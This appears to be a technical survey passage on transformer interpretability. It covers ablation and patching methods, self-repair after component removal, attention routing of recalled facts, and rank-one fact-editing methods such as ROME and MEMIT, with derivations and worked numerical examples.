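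Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later layers needed, and spoofing is the introduction of false information or of a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with zeros can also cause spoofing, because a component that normally writes a large constant vector never writes zeros.

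Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another, chosen for comparison. For example, one might run "The Eiffel Tower is in" and replace an attention head's output at "in" with its output at "in" on "The Brandenburg Gate is in". If "Berlin" becomes more likely relative to "Paris", the head's output carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The prompts should differ as little as possible, so that the swap changes little else.

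Path patching changes a component's output only in the copy of the residual stream that one chosen later component reads. Because the stream is a sum, the later component can be given $x - a + \tilde a$, where $a$ is the original output and $\tilde a$ is its replacement, while every other layer still gets $x$. If only the final readout gets the changed copy, the result is the direct effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect of an ordinary ablation leaves the downstream response.

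In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair as a head's direct effect on the logit minus the drop in the logit when the head is removed. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

### How removal understates importance

Suppose four sources contribute to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" at the last position. The numbers are invented, and normalization is left out.

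| Contribution to the lead of "Paris" | Intact | Head A removed | Head A removed, head B held at its intact output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| A late feed-forward unit | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total lead | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Head A contributes 2 logits to the lead of "Paris", but removing it lowers the lead by only 0.8, because head B writes more and the late unit subtracts less. The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If every later component were frozen, removing head A would lower the lead to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.9 and no downstream response would lower the lead more than removing head A does, so a ranking by removal would put the two heads in the wrong order.

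Whether the order is wrong depends on its purpose. The 0.8 is the relevant figure for someone planning to disable head A, and the 2 for someone explaining what produced the intact prediction. Rushing and Nanda find it unclear what the "true effect" of a fully repaired component is.

### The Hydra effect and early accounts of self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time with outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured how much each later layer's direct effect on the model's top token changed from the intact run. In their examples, removing an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They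 named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

In the intact model, many late feed-forward layers lowered the top token's logit, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These layers erased less when an attention layer that had promoted the token was removed. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, reduced erasure and the response of other attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Feed-forward layers accounted for more of the response deeper in the model, and by layer 23 reduced erasure made up almost all of it. The response was roughly proportional to the removed layer's direct effect, which explained 92% of the variance in the response at layer 23.

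Researchers studying name completion in GPT-2 small had earlier found backup heads and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found repair in the later layers of several model families. The repair was partial on average, but its size varied erratically from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

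The final normalization provides part of this repair, without any response from later layers. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so normalization scales up what is left. If a token has a logit of 15 and a head supplies 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 14.5. A 2% increase in scale raises this to 14.79, recovering more than half of the loss. On the tokens where a head mattered most, Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization repairs about 30% of the head's direct effect, on average across many layers. To get this figure, they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100. They take it as evidence that the effect exists and matters, but warn against reading it as a precise measurement.

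They traced another part of the compensation to small sets of feed-forward units. On more than 40% of the tokens where one Llama-7B head mattered most, the most responsive of the 11,008 units in the last feed-forward layer made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect. Such units often lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less once the head was removed. The most responsive units varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

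Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism was unlikely. They suggested that models may have spare capacity because heads in several layers can do the same job, and the first head to do it also writes a signal that keeps later heads from repeating it. In support, they found heads that write less when the residual stream they read already contains their own output. Other heads, such as those that copy from the previous token, did not seem to have substitutes.

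### Opposition in the intact model

A deletion gives only two measurements of each later component, one before and one after. These can't show whether the component's response changes linearly with the signal or switches on when the signal disappears. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the signal in steps in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that self-repair is the release of opposition already active in the intact model.

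One study asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single attribute. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two feed-forward units with their activations on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

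Let $a(x)$ be a core unit's activation on a statement, $a(x')$ its activation on the partner, $m$ the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. The dose $\lambda$ places any activation on one scale:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta, \qquad \lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

At a dose of 1 the unit has its normal activation, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the partner's activation. The second formula gives the dose for any fixed value $v$, including the values that conventional ablations use.

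Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which takes the activation past its value on the false statement. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the ablation is meant to remove. Mean ablation does better if the average activation is near 2. But when a pair has nearly equal activations, such as 2.1 and 1.9, an average of 2.2 is also a dose of +2 for the true statement. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the dose in a conventional ablation depends on the data and differs for every pair.

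To measure a later component $r$ at a given dose, they held the core at that dose and then swapped the component's activation for the one it has on the partner statement, with the core there at the mirror-image dose. The resulting drop in the verdict margin is the component's contribution $E_r$. They found that it follows a line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

for doses between −1 and 1. A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

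They had chosen the later components from the weights alone, by looking for feed-forward units and attention directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The core could reach 81 of these components. Of those, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. One Gemma unit's contribution rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as the dose fell, changing from opposing the verdict to supporting it. In GPT-2 small, on name completion, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, all with negative slopes.

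These results fit a steady response much better than a switch. In the Paris example, the late unit went from −1.0 to −0.4. If removing head A counts as a dose of 0, a steady response would put the unit at −0.7 at half dose, whereas a switch would leave it at −1.0 until the dose crossed some threshold.

A component counts as a counterweight if it contributes less when the signal is stronger, so "opposition" here includes components that always support the answer. Head B in the example supports "Paris" in both runs, but it has a negative slope because its contribution rises from +0.5 to +1.1 as the signal weakens. The intact model already has this sensitivity, which is trivially true of any fixed network. The substantive finding is that the response is proportional even for small changes, so an edit that only weakens a component should already trigger some of it.

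Ahmad and colleagues can predict part of the response from the weights. The slope tends to be steeper when the core's write column aligns more closely with a component's read rows, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 81 components. The same alignment predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it is not specific to repair. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The earlier 30% is a share of a head's direct effect in a different experiment, so the two figures don't conflict.

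The evidence comes from one main task, measured at a single position, and from components chosen because their vocabulary was readable. The half doses lie between the fitted doses, so another smooth curve could also fit. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1.

### Released suppression and backup heads

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied repair because compression is a kind of damage. It stores weights at lower precision or deletes them, and the rest of the model can hide some of the harm. They used name completion, in which some heads retrieve the right name from the text and later copy-suppression heads push it down again. After removing retrieval heads, they split the outcome exactly:

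$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution lost from the damaged heads, $R$ is the suppression released, $B$ is the change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, $N$ is the effect of the final normalization, and $H$ is the harm that remains at the output. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, $R$, $B$, and $N$ together restored 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from released suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and feed-forward layers.

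Gupta and colleagues used path cuts to remove the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads while leaving it in the stream for everything else. Suppression heads suppressed less, as they had after a full removal. Backup heads, which had written more after a full removal, barely changed or wrote slightly less. Suppression thus depends on the retrieved signal itself, while the backup response seems to depend on other changes that the removal causes in the model.

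This complicates the single account of self-repair but doesn't refute it. A backup head can still respond in proportion to the size of the edit when the effect reaches it through several intermediate layers. However, a direct match between one component's write weights and another's read weights cannot explain a response that persists after the direct path between them is cut.

In a second test, Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their intact outputs to measure how much harm the responses had prevented. The values in the table are in logits, and a negative loss means that the right name had a larger lead after the damage than before it.

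| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model made up for all of the damage, mostly through released suppression. The largest model had little suppression to release, about 5% of its normal margin compared with 25% in the smallest. Its backup heads still protected the answer, but the net change in attention writes was small, perhaps because other heads changed in the opposite direction. The mix of released suppression and repair by attention heads did not vary smoothly with model size. In the 1B model, released suppression contributed nothing and attention heads supplied 1.1 logits of repair.

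Storing the retrieval heads' weights in 4 bits produced a similar trend. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output was 0.55 at 410 million parameters and 0.91 at 12 billion, with some variation in between. Most of the evidence on self-repair comes from small models. If this trend holds for other tasks, relying on that evidence will lead researchers to overestimate how much of an edit large models can compensate for.

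### How far a layer's influence reaches

Experiments with name completion and factual prompts measure how later layers react along the direction of one answer. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead measured the full change in what a later layer adds to the residual stream, relative to the normal length of that addition. They skipped one layer at a time, mainly in Qwen3-8B on grade-school maths problems. They also ran a version of path patching on whole layers, subtracting what one layer adds from the input of a single later layer and recomputing only that later layer.

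In both experiments, removing middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. Skipping a middle layer only while the model processed the question still disturbed later layers while it generated the answer, so attention had carried part of the influence to new positions. The researchers report the same broad pattern in five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

These results and the layer-skipping results of Csordás and colleagues in Llama 3.1 70B both suggest that late layers have little effect on the layers above them, but the two studies differ on how much the earliest layers matter. Both studies skipped attention and feed-forward layers together, so the results don't show which of the two the later layers depended on.

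A layer's output can change little overall even when the Hydra effect is large. A readout direction is one among thousands, and a layer can double its contribution along that direction while the rest of its output stays the same. A late edit can therefore leave nearly all later activity intact, while later layers still strongly counteract its effect on the one token it targets.

### The route of a recalled fact

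Blocking attention between chosen positions shows where information has to travel. Setting the score for a pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, in a range of layers, reduces the later position's attention to the earlier one to zero in those layers. The remaining weights still sum to one.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. On a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in", early feed-forward layers add many attributes associated with the landmark to the vector at "Tower", which need not single out the city at this stage. Later attention heads read that vector and move the requested attribute to the last position, "in". Editing an early feed-forward layer can therefore change which attributes are available at the subject, while editing a later head can change which of them reach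 the last position. Causal tracing, a related method that restores individual states in a corrupted run, has guided much work on where to edit facts.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested at what depth the last position stops depending on earlier tokens. They used four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and changed the earlier tokens' vectors that upper layers received. In questions about capitals, they replaced the vector for "Italy" with the vector for "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was made below a certain layer, but "Rome" when it was made in the top third, because the last position no longer depended on the country's vector.

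Two other manipulations separate the processing of earlier tokens from the reading of them. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the earlier positions halfway up the model, so that all higher layers received the same vectors, accuracy on capitals stayed about the same. When they replaced those vectors with noise of the same length, accuracy survived only if they did so in roughly the top 30% of layers. Between the halfway point and those top layers, the last position therefore still seems to read the subject, although the subject needs no further processing. A feed-forward edit that takes effect at the subject in this range may come too late for higher layers to process it further there, but early enough for attention heads to copy it to later positions.

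How late in the model attention still matters depends on the task. On sums of single-digit numbers, the maths model Llemma-7B tolerated noise only in about the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention in the upper layers made its answers no better than guesses. On reading comprehension, Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only when the freeze began at layer 30 of 32. A late attention layer that seems unnecessary in a test of capitals may be essential for another task.

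Information can leave an altered position even earlier when the prompt itself is corrupted. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted words or numbers in the prompt and then restored the clean vectors at one position at a time. In a 10-layer model trained on number sequences, restoring a corrupted position at the first layer had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the last position. Pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

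The 10-layer model has no feed-forward layers, so attention alone can produce this kind of recovery. Garg and Beck treat it as a separate problem from repair after internal damage, and the two may have different mechanisms. They also found that the first-order forecast of a model's response was much less accurate when the model failed to recover. At the final layer, the forecast's error was 6 to 8 times as large for failures as for recoveries under the full corruption, but the gap was small under a quarter of it.

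### Attention removals, feed-forward removals and the choice of stand-in

Removing an attention layer's output at "in" doesn't change the vector at "Tower", so a later head can copy the same information again. Removing an early feed-forward layer's output at "Tower" changes the vector that all later heads read from that position. Only later computation at "Tower", or a copy of the information already at another position, could compensate for this. Later attention layers should therefore compensate more easily for attention removals, as in the Hydra effect, while early feed-forward removals should affect more of the model.

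The evidence for this contrast comes from separate experiments. Most studies of self-repair removed attention heads. McGrath and colleagues removed both kinds of layer but described the response in detail only for attention. Ahmad and colleagues altered feed-forward units and also found compensating effects, so later layers can offset the loss of a feed-forward signal too. A fair comparison would remove attention and feed-forward outputs that come from the same block and have equal direct effects, and would treat removals at the subject position separately from removals at the last position.

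The choice of replacement could still bias such a comparison. Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. On name completion in GPT-2 small, for the median head or feed-forward layer, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods entirely to spoofing, since their constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do.

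The choice of replacement output also affects normalization. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation reduced the norm of the final residual stream on every token where the head mattered most, and resample ablation did so on 91% of them. A component that writes a large constant to the stream looks much more important under zero ablation than under mean ablation, which leaves the constant in place. If a model's feed-forward layers write larger constants than its attention heads, zero ablation alone could make the feed-forward layers look more important.

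## Writing new associations into feed-forward and attention weights

A weight edit persists after the run, unlike an ablation. Most methods for replacing a stored fact change the last matrix a layer applies before adding its output to the residual stream. This is the matrix of write columns in a feed-forward layer and the output matrix $W_O$ in an attention layer.

The edit has the same form at both sites. If the matrix $W$ multiplies a vector $k$, the layer writes $Wk$. A rank-one edit adds an outer product $r u^\top$ to the matrix, so the layer now writes

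$$(W + r u^\top)k = Wk + (u\cdot k)\, r .$$

The vector $r$ is the new content, and $u$ sets how much of it each input receives. Much of the difference between the two kinds of edit comes from $k$, which holds the activations of the layer's units at one position in a feed-forward layer, but in an attention layer holds the heads' outputs, which combine information from all the positions they attend to.

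Researchers who edit facts call $k$ a key and $Wk$ a value. A key here is the pattern of activations across a whole layer. It is unrelated to the keys that attention heads compute, and it differs from the keys of Geva and colleagues, who treated each unit's read row as a separate key.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to decide where to write. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model produces "Seattle" and the researchers record every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add strong random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually prevents the model from giving the right answer. In the third run, they keep the same noise but restore one state to its clean value. The rise in the probability of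 "Seattle" over the corrupted run is that state's indirect effect.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward writes at the same token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention writes. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

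Meng and colleagues then restored clean states while keeping the feed-forward writes at the last subject token corrupted. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring them in higher layers still did. Freezing attention instead did not have this effect. The feed-forward layers in between therefore had to process the subject before the model could answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers write the subject's attributes and higher attention layers copy them to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues later proposed much the same route.

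The same pattern appears in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found the main site in early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token. They restored several neighbouring layers at once because a single layer's write had little effect. Qwen2.5-7B also had a smaller site in its early attention layers.

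### Deriving the rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues used this result to build an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To replace "Paris" with "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, ROME finds a key for the subject and a value for the new fact, then changes the matrix so that it maps the key to the value.

To get the key $k_*$, ROME runs the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "The Eiffel Tower", and averages the unit activations at "Tower". Averaging makes the key depend less on the text before the subject.

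ROME finds the value $v_*$ by gradient descent with all weights fixed. It substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the feed-forward write at "Tower" and adjusts $z$ to minimize

$$\frac1N\sum_{j}-\log P_z(\text{Rome}\mid x_j + p)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big),$$

where $p$ is the factual prompt, $x_j$ is a random prefix, and $p'$ is "The Eiffel Tower is a". The first term makes "Rome" likely. The second keeps the model's other predictions about the subject close to what they were, so that the Eiffel Tower remains a tower. Because the search runs the rest of the model at every step, $v_*$ is whatever vector leads the later layers to produce "Rome", and it need not point along the readout direction for "Rome".

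The matrix change $\Delta$ must turn the key into the new value while disturbing other keys as little as possible. Let $K$ hold the keys from a large sample of ordinary text, let $C = KK^\top$, and let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the gap between the new value and the old write. If the old matrix is already the best least-squares fit to the associations it stores, the task is to minimize

$$\lVert \Delta K\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta k_* = r .$$

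Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Delta C = \lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\lambda$, so $\Delta = \lambda\, k_*^\top C^{-1}$. The constraint then fixes $\lambda = r/(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$, and the update is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

On any other input with key $k$, the layer's write changes by $s(k)\,r$, where

$$s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

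The edit thus adds the same vector to the layer's output for every affected input, scaled by a number that is 1 for the edited subject. To do this, ROME adds a multiple of $r$ to every unit's write column in the layer. The multiples are largest for units that are active on the subject but rarely active elsewhere, at least if the units' activations are uncorrelated.

### A two-dimensional example

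Take a layer with two units and an output with two axes, Paris and Rome. The first unit is active on much of ordinary text and the second is rarely active. The invented numbers are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

At "Tower" the layer writes $Wk_* = (3, 0)$, or three units of Paris, and the edit should make it write three units of Rome. The gap is $r = (-3, 3)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.125, 1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 1.25$, so $r$ multiplies the row $(0.1, 0.8)$ and

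$$W+\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.3&-2.4\\0.3&2.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&-1.4\\0.3&2.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $(0, 3)$, as required. Without the covariance term, $C$ would be the identity matrix and the row would be $(0.4, 0.2)$.

| Input | Key | Write before the edit (Paris, Rome) | After the edit, with $C$ | After the edit, without $C$ |
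|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tower" | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Text that activates only the common unit | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.6) | (−0.4, 2.4) |
| Text that activates only the rare unit | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1.4, 2.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |

The edit rewrites the fact with or without the covariance term. Without the term, text that activates only the common unit also gets Rome instead of Paris. Adding the term keeps the output for that text mostly Paris but moves the damage to text that activates the rare unit. The term protects text in proportion to how common its keys are in the sample, so a rare subject whose key resembles the edited one gets little protection.

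When Oskin implemented ROME in his 12-layer model, he tested the contribution of $C^{-1}$ by replacing it with the identity. The target token still reached rank five where he wanted it, but the edit promoted it 70 times as far everywhere else as it did with $C^{-1}$.

### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME inserts one fact into one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys and the columns of $R$ the gaps between the new values and the old writes. MEMIT minimizes the squared error over old and new associations together, which gives

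$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000. A larger weight preserves old associations more strongly.

For a single fact this formula reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k_*)^\top}{1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*}.$$

The only difference from ROME is the 1 in the denominator, which makes the edit fall short of its target. In the example above, with $C_0 = C$, the layer would close $1.25/2.25$ of the gap, or 56%. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME imposes the new association as an equality, while MEMIT relaxes it to a least-squares fit.

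MEMIT also divides the work among layers. Tracing in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, pointed to the feed-forward layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first uses gradient descent to find the residual stream vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it were present at the last subject token after layer 8. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. When it reaches layer $l$, it measures the remaining gap at layer $L = 8$ and assigns layer $l$ the share

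$$r_l = \frac{z - h_L}{L - l + 1},$$

where $h_L$ is the current stream after layer $L$.

If the gap is 6 units and each layer delivers its share exactly, layer 3 supplies 6/6 = 1 unit, layer 4 supplies 5/5 = 1, and so on up to layer 8. In a real model, the edit to layer 3 also changes the inputs and outputs of layers 4 to 8. If those changes cancel half of the first unit, the remaining gap is 5.5 and layer 4 has to supply 5.5/5 = 1.1. MEMIT runs the model again after each layer's edit to find the new gap and keys, so it corrects for those changes up to layer 8. Above layer 8, it relies on the search for $z$, which ran through the unedited higher layers.

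Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts from zsRE, a set of questions with short factual answers, into GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. When they used ROME to insert the facts one after another, the model scored 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

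### What a successful edit shows about storage

Meng and colleagues offered ROME's success as evidence that middle feed-forward layers store facts. If they do, editing a fact should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by comparing tracing effects with the success of edits that replaced a true answer with a false one.

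Tracing had almost no value for predicting edit success. According to Oskin's summary of the results, the choice of layer alone explained 94% of the variance in edit success, while the tracing effect explained a fraction of a percent. The raw correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative. So some layers are good places to edit nearly any fact, and knowing where tracing peaks for a particular fact doesn't help to choose among them.

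The average tracing result still has some use. Park and Jo varied the range of layers they edited and found that edits worked across a broad range, and best in the early-to-middle layers, which overlap the traced site but don't match it exactly. They chose their layers by measuring edit success directly.

Tracing finds states in the intact model that carry information needed for the original answer. Editing requires only a place where a new vector can enter the residual stream and reach the heads that read the subject, and gradient descent fits that vector to whichever layer the researcher has chosen. If layer 12 produces "Paris", an edit in layer 6 or layer 15 may still override it, so the edit's success is not evidence about the role of layer 12.

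A successful edit shows that a layer's weights can control the answer, but not that they held the original fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any given fact. If they are right, a successful edit to one of those layers cannot identify where the old fact was stored. Evidence for storage would have to come from the original weights, for instance by showing that removing a particular part of them erases the fact and leaves similar ones intact.

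### Adding attention to the edit

ROME and MEMIT each optimize a value that must account for the whole change in the answer, even if attention normally contributes part of it. In *PMET*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore optimize an attention output and a feed-forward output together, then use only the feed-forward output to update weights. They argue that attention weights need no update because attention mostly holds general patterns for extracting knowledge, along with a small amount of factual knowledge. In GPT-J, the method improved on the best earlier one by 0.4% on average on zsRE.

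*Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IntAttn-Edit, a method that changes attention weights. It treats the attention output matrix $W_O$ as an associative memory. The key is the vector of combined head outputs just before $W_O$, and the value is the vector the attention layer adds to the residual stream. IntAttn-Edit uses the same update formula as MEMIT.

Liu and colleagues base their case for editing attention on causal tracing in Qwen2.5-7B. Feed-forward layers had their largest effect in the middle of the model at the last subject token, as in older models. Attention had a strong effect in roughly layers 1 to 5, at the middle and last subject tokens. They conclude that attention stores facts too.

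The tracing doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the corrupted run, noise covers every token of the subject. Restoring the clean attention output at "Tower" brings back information from "Eiffel", which the model needs to recognize the landmark wherever the facts are stored. Early attention would therefore score highly even if it only assembled the name and the feed-forward layers supplied the facts. Meng and colleagues describe early attention in GPT-J this way.

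IntAttn-Edit uses the tracing results to divide the update between the two sites. For each layer, let $LD$ be the share of the logit gap between the right answer and a common wrong one that restoring the layer brings back. The balance factor is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{\text{attention}} LD}{\sum_{\text{feed-forward}} LD + \sum_{\text{attention}} LD}.$$

The method multiplies the attention update by $\alpha$ and the feed-forward update by $1-\alpha$. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. They edited attention in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 3 to 6 of Mistral-7B, and edited the feed-forward weights in layers 4 to 8 of both models.

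The table compares the method with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a related method that restricts the update to directions in which ordinary keys have very small components. Each method edited 500 facts in one batch. Edit success is the percentage of edited questions for which the model gives the new answer, and locality is the percentage of unrelated predictions that stayed the same.

| Model and data | IntAttn-Edit: success / locality | MEMIT: success / locality | AlphaEdit: success / locality |
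|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 92.1 / 34.4 | 91.1 / 32.5 | 86.9 / 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B, zsRE | 86.2 / 34.4 | 83.6 / 32.8 | 57.5 / 21.1 |
| Mistral-7B, WikiData counterfact | 77.8 / 35.9 | 72.2 / 32.8 | 38.7 / 16.7 |

The advantage over MEMIT is consistent here but small on Qwen, at about one point. In Liu and colleagues' own zsRE results, AlphaEdit scores higher than their method on Qwen at 300 facts, 95.0 against 94.0, although they claim the best success at every batch size. The largest gains came on Mistral, where attention received only a tenth of the update.

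The IntAttn-Edit experiments also varied $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the attention and feed-forward updates. Edit success and accuracy on questions that depend on the edited fact both peaked at moderate values. Giving attention more weight lowered both scores but slightly improved locality and fluency. It is less clear why a mixture works better than either extreme, because IntAttn-Edit also changes more matrices than MEMIT and scales the feed-forward update down. Either change could help even if attention stores no facts. A baseline that gives the attention share of the update to additional feed-forward layers would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

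### One unit against one attention channel

Oskin directly compared feed-forward and attention edits by installing associations of the form "after token A, predict token B" in either a single feed-forward unit or a single attention channel (one of a head's dimensions). His results come from a single-author preprint and his small 12-layer model, so they may not hold for the models in which people usually edit facts.

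He began with a simpler test, multiplying the activation of an existing component without changing any weights. The tokens that a component normally promotes rose on 93% to 94% of trials for units and 88% to 91% for channels, although a channel moved them only about a quarter as far as a unit did at the same strength. A negative activation reverses a channel's effect, as it does a unit's, so the score for channels takes the sign into account.

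To install a new association from token A to token B in a feed-forward layer, Oskin picks the unit with the smallest activations on ordinary text, so that the edit destroys little. Without gradient descent, he replaces the unit's read row with the vector the layer typically receives when A is the current token, and its write column with the readout direction for B.

| | Feed-forward unit, strength 1 | Attention channel, strength 8 |
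|---|---|---|
| Rank of B where A appears | 578 → 1 | 108 → 1 |
| Rank of B elsewhere | 778 → 782 | 826 → 1,142 |
| Loss on held-out text (3.173 before) | 3.181 | 3.501 |
| Edits that meet the full criterion | 32% | 10% |

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token, in nats. The unit raised it by 0.25% and the channel by about 10%. A 10% increase is large for one association because it raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 39%. An edit met the full criterion if it brought B into the top ten predictions where A appears, did not promote B elsewhere, and raised the loss by less than 10%. The loss limit is generous, so fewer edits at either site would be acceptable in practice than met the criterion.

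The two sites differ because attention averages over positions. A value-path edit is scaled by the attention its source receives, as in the earlier Paris and Rome example. A channel installed for A is therefore too weak at A and still partly active at later positions that attend to A, while a feed-forward unit at A gets the full signal.

Oskin's measurements fit this account. The installed channels had an average activation of 0.38 where A was the current token and −0.06 where A was absent. That contrast is about a third as large as a unit's, so the edit needed the extra strength to compensate. The choice of head also mattered. In a separate sweep, the edit worked on 1% of trials when it used the quietest channel in the layer and on 8% when it used the head that responded most sharply to A.

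Feed-forward edits have a similar problem, because a unit may respond weakly to inputs that only resemble A. Oskin's units have no bias term to prevent this, so he subtracted a threshold from the read row, using a direction along which the layer's input is nearly constant. In a further set of trials, this raised the success rate for units from 25% to 75%. The unit must also output close to zero for unrelated inputs. A sigmoid activation outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, and in otherwise identical models that use one, a plain installation promoted B nearly everywhere and almost always failed.

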